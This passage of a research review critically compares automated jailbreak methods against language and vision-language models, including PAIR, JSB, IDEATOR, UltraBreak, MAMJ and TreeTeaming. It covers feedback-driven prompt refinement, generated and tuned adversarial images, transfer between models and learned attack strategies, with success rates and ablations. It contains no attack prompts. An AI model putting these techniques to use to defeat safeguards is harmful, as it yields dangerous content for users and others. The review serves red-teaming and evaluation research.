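The plain request did worst and the full template did best, with the other two in between. Ying and colleagues credit the reasoning. But BAP's template also gives the attacker hints about how to rewrite a prompt, which could help even an attacker that never analyzed a failure. They describe the third method only as a template without chain-of-thought, so it isn't clear whether it included the same hints. It also isn't clear whether all four methods had the same number of attempts.

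A cleaner experiment would compare hints and reasoning together, hints alone, reasoning alone, and neither, with equal query budgets. Without that comparison, BAP shows only that combining instructions, reasoning and repeated attempts works better than synonyms.

PAIR provides a closer test, although only with text. Chao and colleagues removed the instructions that told its attacker to assess each failed attempt, but left the replies and scores in the attacker's history. With Mixtral attacking Vicuna-13B, the success rate fell from 93% to 87%, and the average number of queries per success rose from 13.0 to 14.7. Removing the example prompts from the attacker's instructions instead lowered the success rate to 76%.

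A six-point difference on 100 requests could easily be chance. Unmodified PAIR's success rate against Vicuna varies by almost as much within the same paper, from 93% in this experiment to 88% in the main results. Written reasoning may have helped a little, but the examples clearly helped more. The result also may not apply to current attacker models, because many of them reason before answering without being told to.

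### Diagnosis with ten queries

Tan and colleagues moved the diagnosis from the attacker to the judge. Their attack, Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit (JSB), came out in October 2026 and uses only text. Its judge, Jev, gives probabilities for fixed answer options instead of writing an assessment. It rates how the reply handles the request, how relevant and specific the reply is, and how much of the request it covers. The score combines two of these ratings:

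$$m = P_{\text{engage}} \times S$$

$P_{\text{engage}}$ is the probability that the reply at least partly attempts the request, and $S$ is the reply's specificity, from 0 to 1. A vague reply that almost certainly attempts the request might have values of 0.9 and 1/3, for a score of 0.3. A detailed reply that probably doesn't attempt it might have values of 0.3 and 1, for the same score. The attacker needs different advice in the two cases, but the score doesn't distinguish them.

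JSB converts the ratings into a short sentence about the main weakness. The attacker receives this sentence with the target's reply, a score from 1 to 10 and an instruction for the next attempt. When an attempt improves, the instruction is to keep the approach and fix the weakness. When progress stops, JSB switches to another approach from a prepared list. Once a thread has tried every approach, it restarts from its most successful state.

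Tan and colleagues compared JSB with PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, which uses a library of strategies collected from earlier requests. Each method had ten queries per request and used Mixtral as the attacker model. They identified successful replies with the HarmBench classifier, which none of the attacks used during the search. They tested each target on 100 requests from AdvBench and each open model on another 100 from MaliciousInstruct. The last row shows a separate test with Vicuna-13B as the attacker.

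| Target and requests | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | TAP | JSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, AdvBench (mean) | 58.8% | 59.6% | 72.6% | 84.4% |
| Five open models, MaliciousInstruct (mean) | 78.8% | 72.2% | 87.0% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, AdvBench | 22% | 22% | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, AdvBench | 39% | 44% | 67% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, AdvBench | 2% | 4% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench, Mixtral as attacker | 57% | 45% | 76% | 86% |
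| Qwen2.5-7B, AdvBench, Vicuna as attacker | 37% | 25% | 32% | 78% |

JSB had the highest success rate on every target. Its lead of about 12 points over TAP on the open models is too consistent to be due to chance, but its four-point leads on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 5.5 amount to only four requests each and could be. All four methods succeeded far less often on Claude Haiku 5.5 than on the other targets. With 40 queries per request, JSB reached 31% on that model and TAP reached 25%.

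Tan and colleagues present these results as evidence that detailed feedback helps. But JSB also had a different judge, its own strategy instructions and a different way of restarting failed threads, and no experiment tested JSB with only the diagnostic sentence removed.

The query counts are another reason to doubt that the diagnosis explains JSB's early lead. JSB runs six threads in parallel. If the threads take turns, the first six prompts come before any thread has received feedback, so at most four of the ten prompts can follow a diagnosis, and none can when the budget is five queries. Yet at five queries JSB was already 12 to 14 points ahead of the best rival on three of the open models. If the threads do take turns, something else produced that lead, which could be JSB's opening instructions or its judge, which selects the best of the prompts tried.

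The same problem may affect PAIR, which ran with 30 threads. If its threads also took turns, its first ten queries were all opening prompts, with no refinement. The comparison would then be very weak evidence of how well PAIR uses feedback.

The choice of attacker model can affect results more than the choice of method. When Tan and colleagues replaced Mixtral with Vicuna-13B, TAP's success rate against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76% to 32%, and TAP fell behind PAIR. That 44-point drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the four methods when all of them used Mixtral. An evaluation that names only the method therefore leaves out important information.

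JSB lost only eight points in the same test. Detailed feedback may have compensated for a weaker attacker, although prepared instructions could have had the same effect. The test covered only one target, and others may be less sensitive to the attacker.

Tan and colleagues also varied the score at which JSB stops. Stopping at a lower score uses fewer queries but may leave the attack with a prompt that the final judge rejects. With no ten-query limit, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the average success rate on the open models from 83.2% to 87.8% and the average number of queries from 6.7 to 8.9. A threshold of 0.8 gave a success rate of 90.6% with an average of 13.0 queries. Raising it to 0.9 increased the average to 22.3 queries without improving the success rate.

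### Remembering refusals

The text-only multi-turn attack by Novikova and colleagues, also from October 2026, comes closer to isolating the value of a diagnosis. It deletes failed exchanges from the target's conversation but keeps notes on them for the attacker. Their ablations changed what the attacker remembered while keeping the judge and the query limit the same. They counted a task as won if any of five runs succeeded.

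| Version | Success in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|
| Failed turns deleted, compact notes kept | 51.1% |
| Failed turns deleted, judge's explanation passed to the attacker | 48.3% |
| Failed turns deleted, nothing remembered | 36.1% |
| Failed turns left in the conversation | 35.6% |

Deleting failures without keeping a record of them made almost no difference. Passing on the judge's explanation added about 12 points, and the compact notes added about three more. The attacker with no memory of its failures also used the most tokens per task, 7,570 compared with 6,092 for the full method. Novikova and colleagues think this is probably because it kept writing similar prompts.

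The 12-point gain is the best evidence here that explanations help, but the attacker without memory had neither a record of its failed attempts nor explanations of why they failed. Testing an attacker with only the record would show how much the explanations add.

The sample was also small. Each percentage is the average of two tests, one on Llama-3-8B and one on GPT-4o. The published rates imply that the Llama test had only 15 tasks and the GPT-4o test about 90, but the average weights them equally. One more success on the Llama test would raise the average by 3.3 points, which is more than the 2.8-point difference between 51.1% and 48.3%.

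Good notes also seemed to matter more than a larger attacker model. On HarmBench requests against GPT-4o mini, the method succeeded on 36.7% of tasks with Mistral Small as the attacker and 41.1% with Mistral Large. The best of the three rival methods reached 11.2% with Mistral Large. JSB's success rate similarly fell only slightly after its attacker was replaced. In both studies, an attack that gave its attacker more information depended less on which model was used.

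Novikova and colleagues also checked whether the judge's risk score, which runs from 0 to 100, measures progress. On HarmBench, later success was two to five times as likely once the score rose above 20, but further increases added little. They measured the score's predictive value with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen turn leading to a later success has a higher score than one that doesn't. The AUC was 0.59 to 0.70 on HarmBench and about 0.5, no better than chance, on the other benchmark.

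Conversations that reached the top score band without a success went on to succeed less often (8.7%) than those that peaked between 40 and 60 (18.8%). A new turn normally had to beat the best score so far, so a conversation with a score near 100 used most of its remaining queries on rejected turns.

Notes can also mislead an attacker. In some failed conversations, the attacker repeatedly changed the subject, and the notes recorded the new topic as a promising direction. The notes tracked the attacker's recent progress but no longer reflected the original request. A diagnosis can help the attacker get a reply and still reduce intent preservation, the degree to which the prompt asks for the same thing as the original request.

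The method depends on the attacker controlling the conversation history. Novikova and colleagues point out that a service could keep its own record of refused exchanges, so deleting them from a request would no longer hide them, but they didn't test this defence. All six of their targets were from older model families, and one model judged every reply, so the absolute success rates may not hold for current systems.

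### What has been shown with images

The results for JSB, remembered refusals, and PAIR without its written assessments all come from text-only attacks. BAP used images, but its rewriting experiments didn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A more recent test with images has a similar limitation.

Noheria and Yao (2026), in *Jailbreaks on Vision Language Model via Multimodal Reasoning*, attacked Gemini 2.0 Flash with its adjustable safety filters switched off. Before sending Gemini a prompt, they ask a model whether a content filter would block it and, if so, which of eight reasons applies. The attacker uses that reason to rewrite the prompt, for up to five rounds. A prompt that passes the simulated filter goes to Gemini. If none passes, the method uses a fixed rewriting template.

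On the 265 harmful image-text pairs in the SPA-VL test set, the success rate was 10.57% for the original prompts, 24.15% for the fixed template and 49.81% for the loop. Altering the images as well raised the loop's rate only slightly, to 52.08%. Repeated rewriting with a diagnosis therefore beat one fixed rewrite, but the loop also had more attempts, which may account for much of the difference. No version received the verdict "blocked" without the reason, so the results don't show how much the diagnosis itself helped.

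The judge makes the result harder to interpret. Gemini rates its confidence that an output is safe and its confidence that the output is unsafe, each from 0 to 100. The output counts as safe only if the first rating is more than 10 points higher than the second. An output rated 55 for safe and 50 for unsafe would count as unsafe, and the attack as a success. The judge also doesn't check whether the output answers the original request, so an attack could count as a success even if the rewriting had changed the question.

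Noheria and Yao included harmless prompts as a control. In the harmless half of SPA-VL, rewriting raised the measured success rate from 6.42% to 35.09%, so some of the rise on harmful prompts may reflect the rewriting or the judge rather than a weaker refusal. In the harmless part of a second test set, VLGuard, the rate barely changed, from 7.35% to 7.17%. The results don't explain why the two controls differ.

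A prompt can also fail because the target misreads the image. If a target captions a photograph of a dog as "a horse on a beach", it may have made this mistake, and clearer instructions about word count won't help. BAP's rewriter received the request, the prompt and the reply but not the image, so it couldn't directly check for a misreading. An attacker that can see the image could tell a misreading from a refusal and decide whether to change the image or the text.

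## Changing the image as well as the text

To refine an image, an attacker has to turn the target's reply into a change to the picture. This is hard if the attack adjusts pixels, but easier if a text-to-image model draws the picture from a description, because the attacker can rewrite the description like any other text.

### Tuned pixels and written descriptions

Like the image half of BAP, a pixel-level attack uses a model's weights to tune an image, which can start as random noise. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, search for the image $x$ that minimises

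$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{m} \log p_m(r_n \mid q_n, x)$$

where $q_n$ is a harmful request, $r_n$ is the reply the attacker wants, and $p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ gives that reply. The calculation requires white-box access to every model in the sum. A written reply is a poor substitute, because an image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 colour values and a refusal gives no hint about which of them to change. BAP therefore refines only its text.

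An attacker who generates the image needs only the target's replies and an image generator. If the target misidentifies a dog as a horse, the attacker can request a closer view of the dog in the next description. The attacker has less precise control over the image, since the generator may not follow the description exactly.

Generated images therefore need to be tested for whether they help more than the same number of text prompts would, and tuned images for whether they work on models whose weights the attacker doesn't have.

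### IDEATOR: one attacker for both parts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *IDEATOR*, adapted PAIR's design to image-text pairs in November 2024. Their attacker is itself a vision-language model. In each round after the first, it sees the previous image $x_{i-1}$ and the target's reply $y_{i-1}$, and writes an analysis $a_i$, a text prompt $t_i$ and an image description $d_i$:

$$(a_i, t_i, d_i) = A(x_{i-1}, y_{i-1}), \qquad x_i = G(d_i), \qquad y_i = T(x_i, t_i)$$

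Here $G$ is the image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, and $T$ is the target. The Vicuna-13B version of MiniGPT-4 was both attacker and target. The attack ran seven threads of three rounds each, so it could send up to 21 prompts per request. Human reviewers counted a reply as a success only if it was harmful, relevant and actionable.

On 100 AdvBench requests, the attack succeeded 94% of the time, with an average of 5.34 queries per success. Without an attack, the success rate was 35%. MM-SafetyBench, which uses prepared images and rephrased questions, reached 66%, and the best white-box attack, which tunes image and text together, also reached 94%.

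However, Wang and colleagues don't describe a matched query budget for these comparisons. Their own ablation shows how much the number of prompts matters:

| Rounds per thread | 1 thread | 3 threads | 5 threads | 7 threads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% | 78% | 85% |
| 2 | 55% | 76% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |

With a single prompt, IDEATOR succeeded on 45% of requests, well below the 66% for MM-SafetyBench. Its lead depends on having more attempts.

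The same table allows a rough test of refinement. The top row, with one round per thread, gives the success rate for new image-text pairs without feedback. Three prompts in a single refined thread succeeded on 68% of requests, compared with 64% for three unrefined prompts. But seven unrefined prompts reached 85%, while nine prompts in three refined threads reached 80%. These differences are small for 100 requests. Wang and colleagues are right that more threads and more rounds both raise the success rate, but both also add queries. With similar numbers of queries, refining a pair did about as well as starting a new one.

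### What the image contributed to IDEATOR

Wang and colleagues tested the text and image from each finished pair separately. The text alone succeeded on 86% of requests, with 7.46 queries per success, and the images alone succeeded on 85%, with 5.84. Together they succeeded on 94%. The target rejected the text more often on crime-related topics, while the images did worse on hate speech and self-harm. Combining them may help partly because they fail on different requests.

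All three versions used the same set of pairs, so including the image didn't add attempts. But the attacker had written the text to accompany a picture and had no chance to revise it for use alone. A text-only attacker with its own refinement loop might have closed some or all of the eight-point gap.

Wang and colleagues also tested the pairs developed on MiniGPT-4 against three other models. The pairs succeeded on 82% of requests against LLaVA, 88% against InstructBLIP and 75% against Chameleon, which has a different architecture that processes images and text together from the start. Without an attack, the success rates were between 7% and 16%, and with MM-SafetyBench they were between 22% and 46%. The pairs clearly transferred, but the test didn't include the text alone, so it doesn't show whether the images helped. It also isn't clear how many pairs each model received per request.

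They then used IDEATOR to build VLJailbreakBench, a benchmark of 3,654 image-text pairs. For its harder part, they had Gemini models attack GPT-4o mini and selected pairs that succeeded. In a later test of 11 models in February 2025, judged by a Gemini model, these pairs succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 46% on GPT-4o and 20% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 72% is surprisingly low given that the pairs had all worked on GPT-4o mini before, so some of the original successes may have been lucky replies or judging errors.

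### When an image makes the attack worse

Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Adaptive Prompting Attack on Large Vision-Language Models*, tested text with and without images on newer targets. Their attack holds a conversation with the target, tries three versions of each turn, one in text alone and two with a generated image, and continues from the most promising reply. They ran ablations on 30 HarmBench tasks, with the HarmBench classifier as the judge:

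| Versions available at each turn | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 Vision | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 83.3% | 86.7% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Text alone | 76.7% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Same text with an image | 73.3% | 70.0% | 43.3% | 62.2% |
| Text reworded to rely on the image | 60.0% | 63.3% | 20.0% | 47.8% |

The last three rows are the fairest comparison, since each version sends one prompt at a time. The total number of queries could still differ, because the attacker can repeat a turn. Text alone had the highest success rate of the three on every target. When an image was added to the same text, the attack succeeded on one fewer task each for LLaVA and Qwen, and seven fewer for Llama. Choi and colleagues attribute the larger drop to stronger safety training for images in Llama, which can recognise a harmful subject in a picture.

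In a larger test on 60 HarmBench tasks, adding generated images to Chain of Attack, an existing text-only multi-turn attack, also lowered its average success rate, from 70.6% to 57.2%. Most of the drop again came from Llama, where the rate fell by half.

The attack that could choose among all three versions sent up to three prompts per turn. It beat the text-only attack by 7.8 points with one attempt per task, and by 6.7 points when both had up to three attempts and could learn from earlier failures. Repeating the full attack up to three times without learning from failures raised its success rate by 4.4 points, so extra attempts could account for much of the apparent benefit of images.

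Choi and colleagues did hold the query budget roughly equal when they compared the full attack with three text-only multi-turn methods. The full attack performed best on all three targets. On Qwen, it succeeded on every task with an average of 16.5 queries, while the next-best method succeeded on 86.7% with 20.0. But the text-only methods also plan their conversations differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the image either. A text-only version of the same attack, with the same number of queries, would have isolated it.

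They also report that most of the successful attacks on LLaVA and Qwen used prompts with images. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two of the three versions contain an image, so an attacker choosing at random would include an image about two-thirds of the time.

IDEATOR's image helped, while these images mostly didn't, which may be because MiniGPT-4 is an older and more compliant target. The attacks also differ in that IDEATOR starts a new conversation for each prompt. In both studies, the image was most useful as an alternative when text failed, and neither study supports adding an image to every prompt.

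### The case against transfer of tuned images

If an image tuned on an open model also works on a closed one, the attacker doesn't need the closed model's weights. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with more than 40 open models. They tuned images on each of 30 models separately and on three groups of eight.

Every image jailbroke the model or models used to tune it, usually within 500 optimisation steps. Almost none jailbroke any other model, even one with the same image encoder or language model. Tuning an image on eight models at once didn't make it work on others.

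The exceptions involved closely related models. When two models had the same starting weights and overlapping training data, an image tuned on one raised the other's score for harmful and helpful replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model used for tuning. Tuning an image on eight near-copies of a target model brought the target's score close to the maximum, but this failed when the target's connector had gone through an extra training stage.

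Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks transfer when they change an input that models share, but usually don't when they change a model's internal representation. They note that Rando and colleagues had independently failed to find transfer in 2024.

Suppose two networks calculate the same function but store two internal numbers in opposite orders. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But if the first network reads only its first number and the second reads only its second, adding 1 to the first number changes only the first network's output. For a network with $H$ internal numbers and a second network whose representation is a random rotation of the first, the average size of the effect that carries over, as a share of the original, is about

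$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 numbers, that is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues treat text as an input that models share and an image as closer to an internal change, because it passes through a connector that each model learns separately. In their experiments, text tuned on two models had success rates ranging from 0% to 100% on 14 others. Tuned images transferred only when the models' connectors produced closely aligned vectors. But pixels are also an input that models share, and pixel-level attacks do transfer between image classifiers, which weakens the argument. The explanation depends on treating the image as an internal change, which fits models with a separate connector best.

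### The 2026 claim

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report that a single image tuned on one model can work across many requests and several other models. Their attack, UltraBreak, differs from the 2024 experiments in several ways:

| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models used for tuning | One at a time, or groups of up to eight | One, Qwen2-VL-7B |
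| Target models | Open models, mostly from one research suite | Five other open models and five commercial ones |
| Goal of tuning | Exact wording of chosen replies | Similar meaning |
| Limits on the image | No added constraints | Must survive small shifts and rotations, with little pixel noise |
| Text sent with the image | Plain request | Request with a fixed instruction added |
| Main judge | Claude 3 Opus, rating harm and helpfulness | HarmBench classifier |

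UltraBreak's average success rate across the five unseen open models was 52.2% on AdvBench, compared with 6.0% for plain requests. The corresponding rates were 71.1% and 40.6% on SafeBench, another set of harmful requests, and 58.5% and 35.1% on MM-SafetyBench. UltraBreak uses the same image for every request, so extra attempts at finding a better image can't explain the gains.

The added instruction could explain some of them. Cui and colleagues tested it without the image on four of the unseen models, with these results on AdvBench:

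| Target model | Plain request | Instruction, no image | Instruction and tuned image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |

The instruction alone accounted for nearly all of the attack's success on LLaVA-1.6, but it achieved little without the image on the other three models. The ablation didn't test the instruction with an ordinary picture, and even a blank image can weaken refusals on some models. Still, the particular image made a large difference, because one tuned without UltraBreak's constraints succeeded on only 28% of requests against Qwen-VL-Chat, 2% against Qwen2.5-VL and 9% against GLM.

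### Whether the results conflict

The two sets of results are compatible. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim that transfer attacks are impossible, and they suggest that tuning may need more constraints. Transfer improved when Cui and colleagues added constraints. A 20-token text attack with a vocabulary of 160,000 has about $10^{104}$ options, while the images used by Schaeffer and colleagues have about $10^{1,900,000}$. With so many options, tuning can easily find an image that works on one model for reasons that don't apply to others.

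They also reproduced the earlier failure. On AdvBench, two older tuning methods had average success rates of 5.6% and 5.2% against the unseen models, slightly below the rate for plain requests. These tests used the same targets and judge as UltraBreak, so differences in targets or judge can't explain why UltraBreak did better.

Niu and colleagues (2024) had earlier claimed transfer, but their judging was flawed. They counted a reply as a success if it didn't begin with a listed refusal phrase, so nonsense could count, and they didn't report no-attack rates. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of the published examples to LLaVA without its image, the reply was almost identical. The 2026 study avoids both problems because its classifier rejects vague replies and it reports no-attack rates.

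UltraBreak's constraints produced images with shapes resembling letters. Cui and colleagues think different models recognise these shapes because developers train many of them to read text in images. If so, the attack may transfer because it works partly like printed text, which would also fit Gupta and colleagues' explanation. Neither study tests this directly.

The evidence for transfer to commercial models is much weaker. UltraBreak raised the average success rate across GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku from 20.0% to 32.3%, on a set of requests that excluded the most harmful ones. Cui and colleagues did not test the instruction without the image on these models. On GPT-5, the rate rose only from 24% to 26%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 30% to 20%. Cui and colleagues suggest that the model used for tuning was too small. In their tests with Qwen models, transfer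 generally improved with a larger tuning model or a smaller target.

*Jailbreak Connectivity* (October 2026) claims that images tuned on an open model can get past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tuning process includes a rough model of how other systems refuse. Showing that the image is responsible would require testing the same text with an ordinary image and judging the results by the same rules.

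A tuned image that transfers between models may still add little to a good text attack. When Choi and colleagues added UltraBreak images to Chain of Attack, it succeeded on one more of the 60 tasks against LLaVA-1.6, but on four fewer against Qwen2.5-VL and three fewer against Llama 3.2 Vision.

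## Attackers that learn across requests

Most of the attacks described so far start every request from scratch. In the captioning example, the attacker model needed four rounds to produce the instruction to count words while drafting. With a new photograph it would probably repeat its mistakes, because its history covers only the current request. In round 1, an attacker that had learned from the first photograph would already tell the target to count words.

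To describe this kind of learning, the attacker in the refinement loop needs two more symbols:

$$p_{i+1} = A_{\theta,\phi}(q, h_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the attacker's strategy instructions, the standing text that tells it how to go about every request, and $\phi$ is its weights. Refinement adds to the history $h_i$ and leaves $\theta$ and $\phi$ alone. Learning looks for the instructions and weights that give the highest average score $s$ over many requests:

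$$(\theta^*, \phi^*) = \arg\max_{\theta,\,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_q[s]$$

An attacker can also keep a collection of written strategies and search over it, which amounts to trying several versions of $\theta$.

Luck matters less here than in a refinement loop, because new instructions have to work on many requests to raise the average.

### MAMJ: better instructions, then better weights

Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, improved both the instructions and the weights of one attacker model. (UltraBreak, whose first author is also called Cui, is by a different team.) Their attack, Meta-Adaptive Multimodal Jailbreaking (MAMJ), came out in August 2026. As in IDEATOR, the attacker model writes both the text prompt and a description for an image generator. GPT-4o was the target during learning and also the judge. It scored replies from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5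 counted as a success.

MAMJ learns in two stages. In the first, the attacker's weights stay fixed while a critic model reads each failed attempt and notes why it failed. Another step combines these notes and rewrites the attacker's instructions. The new version is kept only if it beats the old one on the same requests. Part of this procedure comes from GEPA. In the second stage, the instructions stay fixed and reinforcement learning changes the weights, making the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that scored well. The finished attacker then gets two rounds per test request.

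Cui and colleagues tested it on all 1,680 MM-SafetyBench requests. They also re-ran four fixed attacks and two refinement attacks, VisCo and IDEATOR, with the same attacker model and image generator:

| Attack | Rounds | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Seed 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench images | 1 | 10.1% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| SIVA | 1 | 12.1% | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| HADES | 1 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 10.1% |
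| FigStep | 1 | 14.4% | 14.4% | 22.5% |
| VisCo | 4 | 54.2% | 48.0% | 55.8% |
| IDEATOR | 3 | 61.9% | 56.7% | 62.9% |
| MAMJ | 2 | 82.0% | 79.3% | 83.0% |

MAMJ led IDEATOR by 20 to 23 points on every target. The choice of judge doesn't explain the lead. When Seed 2.0 scored the same GPT-4o replies, MAMJ's rate was 81.1% and IDEATOR's was 61.3%.

MAMJ's lead over IDEATOR varied by topic. On GPT-4o, MAMJ succeeded on 339 more requests than IDEATOR. The government decisions scenario accounted for 87 of these, with success rates of 85% for MAMJ and 27% for IDEATOR. MAMJ led by 88% to 73% across the eight scenarios with a plainly harmful phrase, and by 74% to 47% across the five about politics and professional advice, where it is less clear what counts as a harmful answer. The results don't include rates without an attack, so it is unclear how many of these requests the targets would have answered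 when asked plainly.

IDEATOR also made far fewer attempts in the re-run than in the original attack. The re-run's cost analysis lists three target queries per request, which is one thread, while the original attack ran seven threads.

### Which part of the learning helped

An ablation on GPT-4o tested the two stages separately and together. Each figure is the average of three runs:

| | Original weights | Trained weights |
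|---|---|---|
| Generic instructions | 35.4% | 63.2% |
| Learned instructions | 68.7% | 82.0% |

Better instructions alone added 33 points and training alone added 28. Together they added 47, less than the sum, so the two stages probably fix some of the same failures. The paper counts at most 1,092 trial attacks for learning the instructions and 7,680 for training, which added 13 points to the gain from the instructions.

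Cui and colleagues argue that their comparison isolates the value of learning because all the attacks used the same attacker model. But the untrained attacker, which had generic instructions, did much worse than IDEATOR, which uses handwritten ones. The learned instructions beat IDEATOR by only about seven points, though with one fewer round, so most of MAMJ's lead over IDEATOR depends on the trained weights.

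Another ablation kept the weights fixed and varied how the attacker's instructions were revised:

- Revising after one failure at a time gave 56.4%.
- Revising after a group of failures, without diagnosing each one first, gave 62.8%.
- Diagnosing each failure and then pooling the diagnoses gave 68.7%.

All three versions used the same critic model, attacker and search budget, so the result is better evidence for diagnosis than BAP's experiments, which changed several things at once. However, each batch contained only three requests, according to an appendix. A revision therefore drew on at most three failures, and broader lessons could build up only over successive revisions.

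None of the ablations removed the image, so a text-only attacker with the same training might have done as well. Choi and colleagues' results make that a serious possibility.

### Inconsistencies in the paper

The abstract gives MAMJ's success rates as 81.0%, 78.9% and 82.3%, while the results table gives 82.0%, 79.3% and 83.0%. The table is the better source, because its figures for the 13 scenarios are consistent with its averages on all three targets. On GPT-4o, for example, they imply 1,378 successes out of 1,680, which is 82.0%. The abstract also gives a lead of up to 24.1 points over the strongest refinement attack, but the largest lead in the table is 22.6 points.

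A more serious problem is that FigStep's results on GPT-4o and Gemini are identical in all 13 scenarios and in the average, to two decimal places. Two different models would almost never produce such a match, so one row is probably a copying error. The error is more likely in the Gemini row, because FigStep got 14.5% with a similar pattern across scenarios when Seed 2.0 scored the GPT-4o replies again, and the other three fixed attacks reached only about 4% on Gemini.

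The paper also describes its method inconsistently. The main text says in places that the search for instructions used beam search, which develops several candidates at once, but an appendix says it didn't. The main text also describes a graded reward, while the appendix says that the search for instructions counted only success or failure. These discrepancies make the study harder to reproduce, but they don't cast doubt on MAMJ's lead over IDEATOR, which is far larger than any of the numerical errors.

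### Whether two rounds is a fair budget

MAMJ's two rounds per request look economical beside three for IDEATOR and four for VisCo, but they leave out the learning. The two stages together used up to 8,772 trial attacks, each with one query to GPT-4o. Spread over the 1,680 test requests, the average is

$$\frac{8{,}772 + 2 \times 1{,}680}{1{,}680} \approx 7.2$$

queries per request. An evaluator who trained MAMJ to test one model on this benchmark would use more than twice as many queries as with the re-run version of IDEATOR.

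Learning across requests improves efficiency only when the attacker makes thousands of them. MAMJ saves one query per request compared with IDEATOR, so it needs 8,772 requests to offset the queries used in training. Cui and colleagues get a similar figure, 8,892, from estimated computation. Spreading the training computation over 11,760 attacks, covering three targets and four defences, they estimate that MAMJ used about 8% less computation overall. Training the weights took about 12 hours on 48 Nvidia H100 processors, and generating images accounted for nearly all of the estimated computation.

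A fairer comparison on GPT-4o would give IDEATOR seven queries per request. That could make a large difference, because IDEATOR's success rate rose steeply with the number of prompts in its original tests, although those tests targeted a much weaker model.

MAMJ did all its learning on GPT-4o, so the developers of Gemini and Seed 2.0 would have seen only two queries per request. That is the relevant count for a developer who wants to know whether rate limits or monitoring would stop an attack, but a researcher comparing learning with refinement as a use of queries needs to include the training queries too.

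### TreeTeaming: a search over written strategies

*TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, March 2026) leaves the attacker's weights unchanged and searches for strategies instead. It stores them in a tree, with broad categories as branches and specific approaches as leaves. One language model decides whether to refine a promising strategy or propose a new one, and another turns the strategy into images and text. When an attempt fails, a third step classifies the reason, which the attacker uses to revise the attempt. The most common reason for a strategy's failures then guides changes to the strategy itself.

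On 500 harmful requests, TreeTeaming had an average success rate of 89.5% across 12 targets. It reached 87.6% on GPT-4o, 76.4% on Qwen3-VL-235B and 61.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates aren't comparable with MAMJ's, because the requests and the judge were different.

TreeTeaming was also allowed more attempts than the fixed attacks in the comparison, which had five per request. It tries up to 15 strategies, making up to five attempts per request with each. If a request counts as a success when any strategy works, the attacker could make up to 75 attempts at it. That scoring rule would explain why the success rate rises with the number of strategies. TreeTeaming also developed its strategies on samples of the test requests, whereas MAMJ used a separate training set.

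Even so, one fixed attack, MML, did better on GPT-4o. It needs a target with strong image skills, and it succeeded on 97.8% of requests against GPT-4o, 60.4% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none against LLaVA-1.5. The MAMJ study left MML out, so its range of 10% to 14% for fixed attacks understates what they can do against GPT-4o. A search may be more useful for finding an approach that suits each target than for beating the best fixed attack on any one of them.

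Li and colleagues tested the tree by replacing it with an unsorted list of strategies. The success rate fell from 87.6% to 71.8% on GPT-4o, but only from 92.0% to 87.8% on Gemma 3 27B and from 96.4% to 94.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Organising the strategies seems to matter most on harder targets, although three models are too few to be sure.

Carrying out a strategy well mattered more than having a stronger model choose it. On Qwen3-VL-235B, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to build the prompts and images raised the success rate by 13.4 points, while using a stronger model to choose strategies raised it by 4.2 points. Neither change helped much on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the best combination reached a 65.0% success rate.

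### VERA-V: a new attacker for each request

Liao, Lochab and Zhang (2026), in *VERA-V*, change the attacker's weights but start again for each request, so nothing carries over from one request to the next. The method first appeared in October 2025. For each request, it trains a small model to produce many different pairs of text and image description, which it combines into one picture. The training objective is

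$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log P(y^* \mid x) + \log P(x) - \log \pi(x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a pair, $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the attacker writes it, and $y^*$ is a harmful reply. The first term rewards pairs that are likely to get such a reply. The second favours plausible wording, and the third favours variety, since it is larger when the attacker spreads its probability over many pairs. An attacker without access to the target's weights can't calculate the first term, so a judge's score takes its place.

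On 200 HarmBench requests, VERA-V succeeded 67.8% of the time against GPT-4o and 72.0% against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over two judges. The best of three fixed attacks, CS-DJ, reached 14.0% and 53.0%. Much of the lead could come from extra attempts, since VERA-V keeps sampling batches of prompts until one succeeds or its budget runs out. Liao and colleagues report that it also beats sampling without learning, which is a more informative comparison.

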